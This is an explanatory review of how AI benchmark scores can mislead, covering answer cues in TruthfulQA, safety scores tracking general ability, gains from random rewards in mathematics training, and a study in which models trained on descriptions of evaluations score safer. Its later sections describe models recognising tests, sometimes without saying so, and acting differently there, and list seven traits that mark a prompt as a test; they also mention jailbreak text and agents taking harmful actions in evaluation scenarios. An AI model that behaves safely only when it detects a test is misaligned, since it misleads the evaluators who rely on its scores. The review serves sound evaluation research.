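The remedy is also similar. Lin and colleagues' control questions differ from the originals by a few words and have straightforward answers. If each control had a true and a false answer written for it, some could serve as items on which "no" is wrong. To get credit for both an original question and its control, a model would then have to deny the misconception and accept the ordinary fact. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs instead.

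### Audit-Prune on one pair

Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score for how strongly it supports the pattern that the classifier exploits. Let $x_{i,f}^{+}$ and $x_{i,f}^{-}$ be the values of feature $f$ for the true and false answers in pair $i$, and let $\sigma_f$ be the feature's standard deviation. The standardised gap for the pair is

$$\Delta z_{i,f} = \frac{x_{i,f}^{+} - x_{i,f}^{-}}{\sigma_f}.$$

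Let $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ be the average gap over all pairs and $\beta_f$ the weight that the logistic regression gives the feature. The score is

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f| \, |\Delta z_{i,f}| \; \mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f} \cdot \overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap and 0 otherwise. A feature therefore counts only when the pair follows the general pattern, and counts more when its gap is large and the classifier relies on it.

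In an invented pair about swallowing chewing gum, the true answer is "Nothing. It comes out the other end," and the false one is "It sits in your stomach for seven years." The weights and standard deviations behind the table are also invented.

| Feature | True answer | False answer | Standardised gap | Weight | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | 1 | 0 | +2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
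| Number of negations | 1 | 0 | +2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Hedging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Words | 7 | 8 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average word length | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of distinct words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The pair scores 1.85. Length adds nothing to the score because the false answer is longer in this pair, while true answers are slightly longer in TruthfulQA as a whole. If the false answer had contained the negation, both negation features would also have added nothing.

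The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates the scores and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold. It then goes through the removed pairs and puts back any that the threshold allows. Refitting makes a large difference, since removing pairs in the order of their original scores never got the AUC below 0.583.

With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and put back. On the 476 pairs, the AUC is 0.528 and the accuracy is 52.2%. Many of these pairs still have a negation in only one of the two answers. The method balances the dataset as a whole by keeping pairs that go against the pattern, so a model that tends to pick answers with negations is right on some pairs and wrong on others.

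### What the pruning removed

Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad because all 37 categories keep at least one pair, but the losses vary widely between categories. The misconceptions category keeps 78 of its 100 pairs, and questions that invite confusion between two people keep 19 of 23. Superstitions keep 6 of 22, myths and fairytales 6 of 21, and the paranormal 10 of 26.

Those are the topics where the true answer is most often that nothing happens or that no such thing exists. They are also good examples of what TruthfulQA was written to test. A model that favors negative answers gains less from doing so on the cleaned set, but that set is also partly a different test, with fewer questions about superstitions and relatively more about mix-ups involving people and places.

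Audit-Prune removes these six cues more thoroughly than AFLite, which deletes examples that linear classifiers can easily predict from a model's embeddings. When both keep 476 pairs, the AUC is 0.528 for Audit-Prune and 0.603 for AFLite. Namjoo and colleagues say this is expected, because Audit-Prune works directly on the six features used in the comparison. The 0.528 is probably slightly optimistic, because Audit-Prune used the AUC to choose which pairs to keep.

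It would be more informative to train a classifier like Chandak and colleagues' on the answers from each cleaned set. If the classifier still scored near 83% on the 476 pairs, either the six features were a small part of what it had been using or it had been relying on knowledge. GoldenSwag is a reason not to assume the score would fall.

### Training on answers that look true

The most useful experiment in *Judging by the Cover* tests what a model learns from such pairs. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs about misconceptions in which the cues favor the false answer. The true answer is a short, positive statement, while the false one is longer, opens with a negation and contains a hedge. For example, the true answer about whether juice cleanses can detox your body is that healthy organs eliminate toxins without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated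 toxins like fresh juice".

They then kept nine pretrained models fixed and trained a logistic regression on each model's representations of TruthfulQA's true and false answers. This is close to a reward model in which only the scoring layer learns. They trained each regression on all 790 pairs, on random sets of 476 pairs, and on the cleaned set of 476. The table gives accuracy on the flipped pairs in percent, where chance is 50. The figures for random sets are averages over ten draws.

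| Pretrained model | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Cleaned 476 | Significant gain over all 790? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | Yes |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 | Yes |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | Yes |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | No |
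| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | No |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | No |

A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B, the backbone in Fan and colleagues' main experiments, scored 26.7%, so it must have learned something that made it choose the false answers more often. Training on the cleaned pairs raised its score to 45.0%, while training on a random set of the same size did not help. This is direct evidence that training on pairs like TruthfulQA's can teach a cue instead of the intended judgement.

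Four of the nine classifiers didn't improve significantly, including all three built on Qwen models. Three of those four were already above chance after training on the full set, so they had less room to improve. The comparison with random sets is fairer because it holds the amount of training data constant, and it makes the result for Qwen2.5-3B look stronger. That classifier averaged 44.4% when trained on random sets, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and 63.4% when trained on the cleaned set. Qwen2.5-0.5B shows no sign of a benefit in either comparison.

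"Recovered" is also too strong for some of the five classifiers that improved. Those built on Llama and BGE-large stayed below 50% after cleaning. A classifier using only the six features got every flipped pair wrong, even when trained on the cleaned set. The cleaned set leaves only a weak link between those features and truth, but a classifier with no other information still uses that link to decide every pair.

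The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the flipped pairs, and some are strange because it is hard to state a myth in a sentence full of negations. Another language model checked for changes of meaning and flagged 40 of 111 false answers as no longer making quite the original claim. Namjoo and colleagues checked every pair against sources and kept the flagged answers because they were still false. Awkward sentences may lower every classifier's score, but they can't explain why the same classifier does better on the same sentences after training on different pairs.

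Namjoo and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 131 ordinary factual pairs that Claude models wrote without regard to the cues. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 62.9% after training on all of TruthfulQA, 61.4% with random sets and 60.6% with the cleaned set. Cleaning therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points beyond the effect of having less data. All three scores are low, so none of these classifiers had learned much about telling true from false.

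### A cue is available, but do scores depend on it?

This evidence shows that TruthfulQA's answers contain a cue that a classifier can learn by training on them. A chatbot that has never trained on the pairs may still answer from what it knows, a point Chandak and colleagues make about their own results. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options, Qwen3-4B scored 41% from the options alone after they trained it to do so, but only 23% when they prompted it without that training.

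Two studies compared model rankings to test whether scores depend on such cues. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched six common-sense datasets for pairs of questions whose right answers could serve as each other's wrong answers. Both questions in a pair then had the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A model that ignores the question can only score 50% on the resulting 820 items. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these items as on the original datasets, and Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models don't owe their ranks to cues in the options.

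Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full TruthfulQA and on the 476 pairs left after cleaning. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.961 and fell below 0.915 in 8% of cases, so cleaning changed the order little more than removing pairs at random would.

This is reassuring for anyone comparing the truthfulness of two quite different models. The 14 models range from a small version of GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and differences that large will remain after most changes to a test. But a ranking can stay the same while every score is too high, as it would if a preference for negation added five points to each model's score.

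Rankings are even less help with a single model whose score has risen after unrelated training. Suppose the cue favours the true answer in 60% of the pairs, favours the false answer in 20%, and is absent from the rest. If training makes the model slightly fonder of denial, it might correct a tenth of the model's results in the first group and spoil a tenth in the second. Its accuracy would rise by

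$$0.1 \times 60 - 0.1 \times 20 = 4 \text{ points},$$

although the model knows nothing new. The same shift in the other direction would lower the score by about as much and could pass for a loss of truthfulness, which is a possibility to rule out when insecure code or any other narrow training lowers a TruthfulQA score.

Anyone with the item scores can check for this by sorting the pairs by whether the six-feature classifier picks the true answer. If the model has become more truthful, it should improve on both groups, whereas a model that has come to prefer denials would improve on the pairs the classifier gets right and do worse on those it gets wrong. The same check works for safety pairs, using refusal phrases and length instead of negation.

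## Safety scores that rise with general ability or after any training

A safety score can rise because general ability improved or because training brought out something the backbone could already do. Both explanations apply even if the wording of the pairs doesn't reveal the answers.

### How closely safety scores follow ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the link between general ability and a range of safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the chatbots differed most, known as the first principal component. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each chatbot, and $w$ holds the weights, the capability scores are

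$$C = Bw.$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the highest and lowest results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
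| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picks the truth over a misconception | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Writes answers that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists machine-generated text that provokes harmful answers | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
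| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general ability. This makes possible what they call safetywashing, in which a developer presents an ordinary capability gain as safety progress.

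The chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what is right, while the sycophancy test measures what a model does, and their correlations with general ability have opposite signs. A pairwise safety test is closer to ETHICS because it tests whether a reward model recognises the better answer, so we should expect general ability to raise the score.

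Some of the correlation may come from artifacts. The 12 capability tests include HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which, like TruthfulQA, contain cues to the right answers. Models that exploit such cues well would do well on all three.

### Subtracting the expected gain

If general ability raises safety scores, we can estimate how much of a rise it explains. Take five invented models:

| Capability score | Safety score (%) | Safety predicted by the line |
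|---|---|---|
| −2 | 52 | 52 |
| −1 | 57 | 56 |
| 0 | 58 | 60 |
| 1 | 65 | 64 |
| 2 | 68 | 68 |

The best-fitting straight line is $S = 60 + 4C$, so each extra point of capability goes with 4 points of safety. Now suppose that training on mathematics raises another model's capability score from 0 to 1 and its safety score from 60% to 66%. The part of the gain that capability doesn't predict is

$$\Delta S - 4\,\Delta C = 6 - 4 = 2 \text{ points}.$$

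The five models' own scores are up to 2 points off the line, so this remainder is weak evidence of anything specific to safety. The Spearman correlation is exactly 1 here, but it wouldn't help with this calculation because it doesn't measure the line's slope.

The slope may also overstate how much general ability raises safety scores, because developers of more capable models may spend more on safety training. A better estimate would come from giving one model several kinds of unrelated training and measuring how its capability and safety scores change together.

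A reward model's scores on the other parts of the benchmark can serve as a rough measure of its capability. In the main run of Fan and colleagues' web-text experiment, the peak gain was smaller on safety than on the four subsets other than safety and mathematics, so this comparison gives no sign that safety improved more than everything else.

### A skill can depend on ability and still be real

Some safety skills require general ability. A model that doesn't know two medicines interact can't warn anyone about the interaction. If it learns pharmacology and starts giving the warning, it has become safer in that respect. Subtracting the capability gain from its safety score would remove the improvement that matters to a patient.

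Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can follow ability closely and still measure a real safety property. They object to crediting safety research for gains in such a property and to directing effort at it, because it will probably improve anyway as models get more capable, and safety researchers could work on problems that won't. This seems reasonable as advice on research priorities, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular model now judges harm better.

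The correlation can show whether the more capable models in a given group score higher on safety. It can't show that the test measures harm, that ability caused the higher scores, or what changed in one model during training. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test with randomly assigned labels would have a correlation near zero.

A different score can sometimes remove the effect of ability. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% scores $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, while one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Lower is better, so the first model looks better calibrated, although both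 are perfectly calibrated. Across chatbots, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

### Answers that people prefer can still be unsafe

A chatbot that people judge to be better overall isn't necessarily safer either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two chatbots' answers to a medical question. The clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, where a negative rating means a clinically meaningful problem.

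GPT-OSS 120B, the most preferred model, got a negative harmlessness rating 18.0% of the time. The rate was 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last. Across the 12 models in the paper's main results, the rank correlation between a model's place in the preference ranking and this rate works out at about 0.06, or almost no relationship. The paper reports −0.64, which these results don't reproduce.

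The clinicians' individual choices are more reassuring than the ranking. In about 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, the preferred answer was rated safer than the other in about 54% of cases, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%. So when the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians preferred the safer one about 93% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings, and may have rated the preferred answer more favourably.

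The ranking and the individual choices can both be right, because a preference counts once, however bad the losing answer was. A model can win most comparisons with excellent answers and still give dangerous ones in a fifth of cases. The models also faced different questions, and those that can read images got more of the hard cases, including heart traces, where 87% of ratings found an accuracy problem. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rates therefore don't rank the models by safety.

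They also report that surface features predict preference slightly better than the safety ratings do. But those features include length and clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, and an incomplete medical answer can be unsafe. The comparison would be more convincing if length were the only surface feature.

### Mathematics scores that rise with random rewards

The other possibility is that training only brings out what a model can already do. The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards an answer with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this with rewards that were uninformative or wrong, and trained several models with GRPO, the method that Fan and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, started at 49.4% on MATH-500,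 a set of 500 competition problems, and improved with every reward they tried:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from the reward. Llama and OLMo models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell when the reward came from a coin flip or favored wrong answers. If the team had tested only Qwen models and rewarded only right answers, the 29-point gain would have seemed to come from learning from correct solutions.

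### Existing habits or remembered answers

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model writing code in more of its answers. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%.

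They then tested whether the habit causes the gain. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded the required format only in answers without Python, the gain disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers without Python still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation.

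One hypothesis is that random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits through clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from rewarding further increases once a token's probability has grown by a set factor, typically 1.2. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, while one that starts at 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to write.

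Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model is mostly remembering the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after it was. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards did not reliably help, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

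The completions are strong evidence that Qwen had seen the problems. The new arithmetic is a weaker test of why random rewards help, because long sums with fractions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Competition problems from different years are a closer comparison. In Shao and colleagues' results, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than the model, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, but each exam has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

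Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes got worse with it on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they calculate is too few to matter. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had been further trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but didn't help a smaller Qwen model. They conclude that stronger models gain more, whatever their family. But they acknowledge that this Llama model also shows signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorization.

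Their mathematical explanation is incomplete too. If $n$ of a model's $G$ answers to a problem are right, the total reward that random scoring gives to the right answers, after subtracting the group average, has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

With 16 answers, the variance is 1 if 8 are right and 0.44 if 14 are right. The lower variance explains why training is steadier for strong models, but a mean of zero doesn't explain why their scores rise.

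*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested checkpoints saved during a model's pretraining. Early checkpoints barely improved with any reward, while later ones improved with correct rewards. At some intermediate stages, random rewards also produced high accuracy in some runs. The effect of the rewards evidently depends on what the model has already learned.

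Habit and memory both have counterparts in safety. Suppose a chatbot refuses harmful requests 65% of the time, and some unrelated training makes its commonest behaviour commoner by squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. It would then refuse

$$\frac{0.65^2}{0.65^2 + 0.35^2} = 78\%$$

of the time. A chatbot that started at 35% would drop to 22%. The same training would look good for safety with one chatbot and bad with the other, and neither would have learned anything about harm. As for memory, researchers could give a backbone the first part of each public safety prompt and see how often it completes the rest.

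### Chat training that improves mathematics

Random rewards are an extreme case, but different kinds of ordinary training can also have surprisingly similar results. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, all with the same algorithm and number of prompts. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects, everyday chat requests or mixtures of these. The reward came from checking the answer, a reward model, or both.

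MATH-500 accuracy rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0% in all eight runs. Training on mathematics with checked answers gave 79.8%, and training on chat with a reward model gave 79.2%. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts gave 76.4%. Mathematics training also raised a programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%, about as much as chat training did. Errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, so better presentation of answers can't fully explain the gains.

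Scores for open-ended conversation depended much more on the training. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, mathematics training raised the model's score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. The choice of data can therefore matter a lot for one skill and very little for another, and it's hard to know in advance how much it matters for safety.

These results come mostly from Qwen models, and Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorised test problems in the Qwen3 series. Chat training isn't necessarily free of mathematical content either, since the reward model may score good reasoning higher. None of the eight runs measured safety.

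Some training lowers scores. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model to imitate 5,000 written answers instead, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 65.8% with mathematics solutions and 46.2% with chat. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence in its own programs. One version peaked at 16.6% on a coding benchmark after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that a model rewarded for passing real tests had reached at step 100. But every version rewarded for confidence later stalled or declined, which peak scores alone would not show, and average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer.

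### What a fair comparison needs

A claim that mathematics training improves safety needs a comparison with other training, because the score before training is a poor guide to what would have happened without the mathematics. Each comparison removes a different explanation:

| Compare the mathematics-trained model with | If its safety gain is no larger, then |
|---|---|
| The untrained model at its best, with ordinary prompts or a well-fitted scoring layer | The starting score was too low |
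| A model trained on the same data with random labels | The labels taught it nothing about safety |
| A model trained the same way on novels or cookery pages | Mathematics wasn't needed |

The starting score should be measured more carefully than it usually is. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered Qwen's initial accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the format. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the initial score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting. The equivalent baseline for a reward model keeps the backbone unchanged and fits only the scoring layer on a small set of general preferences. A weak baseline can make training seem to contribute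 more than it did. Fan and colleagues, for example, got most of their gain on MATH with an untrained reward model.

Suppose the safety gain is 1 point with random labels, 5 with novels and 6 with mathematics. Then about 4 points come from learning to match a passage to its continuation, and about 1 from the mathematics. The control data must match the mathematics in quantity, text length and number of updates, or those differences could explain the gap. One experiment on models trained on descriptions of evaluations uses ordinary web documents as the control.

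A 1-point difference means little without repeat runs. If results vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of $s$ points, the number of seeds each kind of training needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points is roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $s = 3$, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 6 seeds, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 140. Starting the mathematics run and its control from the same random scoring layer should lower these numbers, because a lucky or unlucky start then affects both. Researchers should also fix the checkpoint in advance, or choose it with separate data, instead of using each run's highest-scoring checkpoint.

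Running more seeds on one model can't replace testing other models, since a hundred runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B would only have confirmed that random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues recommend testing models with different pretraining and using random rewards as a standard baseline. For a safety claim, two or three model families would be a reasonable minimum, including one such as OLMo whose training data is public, so that researchers can search it for the test items. If mathematics training beats its control in only one family, the result may still be real, but it is as much about that family's pretraining as about mathematics.

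## Models trained on descriptions of evaluations score safer

A chatbot's safety score can also rise because the chatbot has learned what tests look like. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained three models on documents about how AI evaluations are designed. The documents contained no test items, but afterwards the models scored safer on most of the safety tests.

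The team suspects that models can pick up the same knowledge in ordinary pretraining, from research articles and social media posts about AI benchmarks.

### Seven traits and no test items

The documents cover seven traits that often distinguish a test from ordinary use:

- verifiable structure, such as a question with a fixed answer format
- conflicting goals
- ethical dilemmas
- harmful requests
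- inconsistent environments, in which details of the scenario don't fit together
- placeholders instead of real names or data
- unusual access to files or systems

Deckenbach and colleagues generated documents totaling about 15 million tokens for each trait, 106 million in all. They trained the models to predict the next token in these documents, as in pretraining, so nothing in the training directly rewarded refusing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

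The three models were Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and GLM 4.7 Flash, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. As a control, the team trained copies of Qwen3 and GLM on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages. The control for Nemotron was an earlier model that other researchers had trained on synthetic documents. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, those documents taught the model that it should add type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations. This control therefore also learned something about evaluations, though not the seven traits. The project page gives no web-page control for Nemotron.

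The safety tests were:

- AgentHarm, which gives an AI agent harmful tasks
- StrongREJECT, here with text added to each harmful request to get around the model's safety training
- Triggers, which has hypothetical and realistic prompts
- OR-Bench, which has harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful
- Agentic Misalignment, in which an agent at a fictional company has a motive to do something harmful

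GPT-4.1 judged the responses, except on Agentic Misalignment, where GPT-4o did.

### Results for each model

The table gives percentages before and after training on the trait documents, with the control in brackets. All rows except the last show refusals.

| Test | Nemotron | Qwen3 | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 9.7 → 30.7 (16.5) | 8.0 → 22.7 (5.1) | 50.0 → 43.4 (44.9) |
| StrongREJECT | 38.3 → 55.9 (18.6) | 24.0 → 33.9 (10.5) | 95.5 → 85.8 (95.2) |
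| Triggers, hypothetical | 47.0 → 55.5 (49.5) | 31.0 → 46.0 (17.5) | 63.0 → 63.0 (62.5) |
| Triggers, realistic | 68.0 → 68.5 (61.5) | 45.0 → 60.0 (32.0) | 71.5 → 76.5 (69.0) |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts | 72.0 → 80.0 (71.0) | 78.0 → 78.0 (61.0) | 84.0 → 88.0 (86.0) |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts | 4.5 → 12.2 (6.5) | 8.8 → 8.2 (7.0) | 26.1 → 23.0 (43.5) |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 39.7 → 2.8 (27.3) | 37.0 → 8.8 (41.7) | 18.7 → 8.3 (8.0) |

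Qwen3's results are the clearest. Training on web pages made it less safe on every test of harmful behaviour, while training on the trait documents made it safer on all but one, where it stayed the same. If further training of any kind tends to weaken Qwen3's safety training, the comparison with the original model understates the effect of the trait documents.

Nemotron had the largest gains, but its control showed about a third of the rise on AgentHarm and a third of the fall on Agentic Misalignment. Nemotron also refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts after the training.

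GLM's results are mixed. It refused less often on AgentHarm and StrongREJECT. Its harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell by more than half, but they fell just as much after training on web pages. Deckenbach and colleagues say their controls rule out generic effects of further training. This seems right for Qwen3, but it's too strong for GLM.

They also rated how harmful the answers were when a model didn't refuse. On AgentHarm, Nemotron's average fell from 66.1 to 59.1 out of 100. But such an average can fall without any answer changing, because a model that starts refusing the worst requests is left with the milder ones. Counting each refusal as zero harm avoids this problem. If a model refuses a share $q$ of requests and its other answers average a harm of $h$, its overall harm is

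$$(1-q)\,h.$$

On AgentHarm, overall harm falls from 59.7 to 40.9 for Nemotron and from 69.7 to 54.8 for Qwen3. It also falls slightly for GLM, from 24.7 to 20.6, even though GLM refuses less often. On StrongREJECT, however, GLM's overall harm rises from 0.19 to 0.59 on a five-point scale.

### Telling requests apart or refusing more readily

OR-Bench has both harmful and harmless prompts, so it can show whether a model got better at telling them apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use two measures from signal detection theory for this. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

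$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two kinds of prompt better, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily. Like the AUC for XSTest, $d'$ doesn't change when a model simply becomes readier to refuse everything, provided its inclination to refuse follows normal curves of equal width for the two kinds of prompt.

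Applied to the OR-Bench refusal rates, the formulas give:

| Model | $d'$ before | $d'$ after | $d'$ of control | $c$ before | $c$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 2.28 | 2.01 | 2.07 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.76 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| GLM | 1.63 | 1.91 | 1.24 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

Nemotron became much more likely to refuse and, if anything, slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. GLM may have become slightly better at telling them apart. If each rate comes from 200 prompts, these changes in $d'$ have standard errors of a little over 0.2, so either could be noise. The gap between GLM and its web-page control is too large to be noise, because the control refused 43.5% of the harmless prompts.

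A shift in readiness like Nemotron's is easy to produce. When Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompts of 13 models, $c$ changed much more, and more consistently, than $d'$.

### Responses that never mention a test

Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. Deckenbach and colleagues had a language model grade each reasoning trace on a four-level scale, from no awareness of a test to using awareness of the test to decide what to do. Its grades matched a human annotator's 87% of the time. They then repeated the comparison using only responses that never mentioned being tested. Nemotron was still safer on five of six measures, with refusals up by 8.9 points on average, and Qwen3 was safer on four, with refusals up by 9.1 points.

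So the gains don't depend on the models stating that they are being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 12.5%, but Opus 4.6 was less likely to bring up the possibility of a test unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

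A model's writing is also weak evidence of what it represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal in six models' activations that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Across individual prompts, the signal's correlation with what the models wrote about being tested never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations did as well or better. In Montoya, Haskins and Adams's *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a Nemotron model trained to use more type hints in tests still used more of them there, by 7 points, after the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning. In a smaller Qwen model, the gap was 65 points.

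Filtering out responses that mention testing can also distort the comparison. If the trained and original models mention testing in response to different prompts, their remaining responses will answer different sets of prompts.

It's also possible that the models didn't recognise most of these tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to discuss testing in its reasoning. The model added the sign to about 90% of its answers on TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to none of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and to only 1% on AgentHarm. When told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, it added the sign to 94% of its HarmBench answers, so it was able to use the sign on that benchmark.

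This is some evidence that recognition isn't the explanation, but that model hadn't read documents listing harmful requests among the signs of a test. Before its special training, it said in 14% of its HarmBench responses that someone might be testing it, so the sign doesn't seem to appear every time the model suspects a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's activations, and none was reliable. Inspecting the internals of the models trained on trait documents therefore might not show whether recognition is the explanation either.

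### Documents that teach caution

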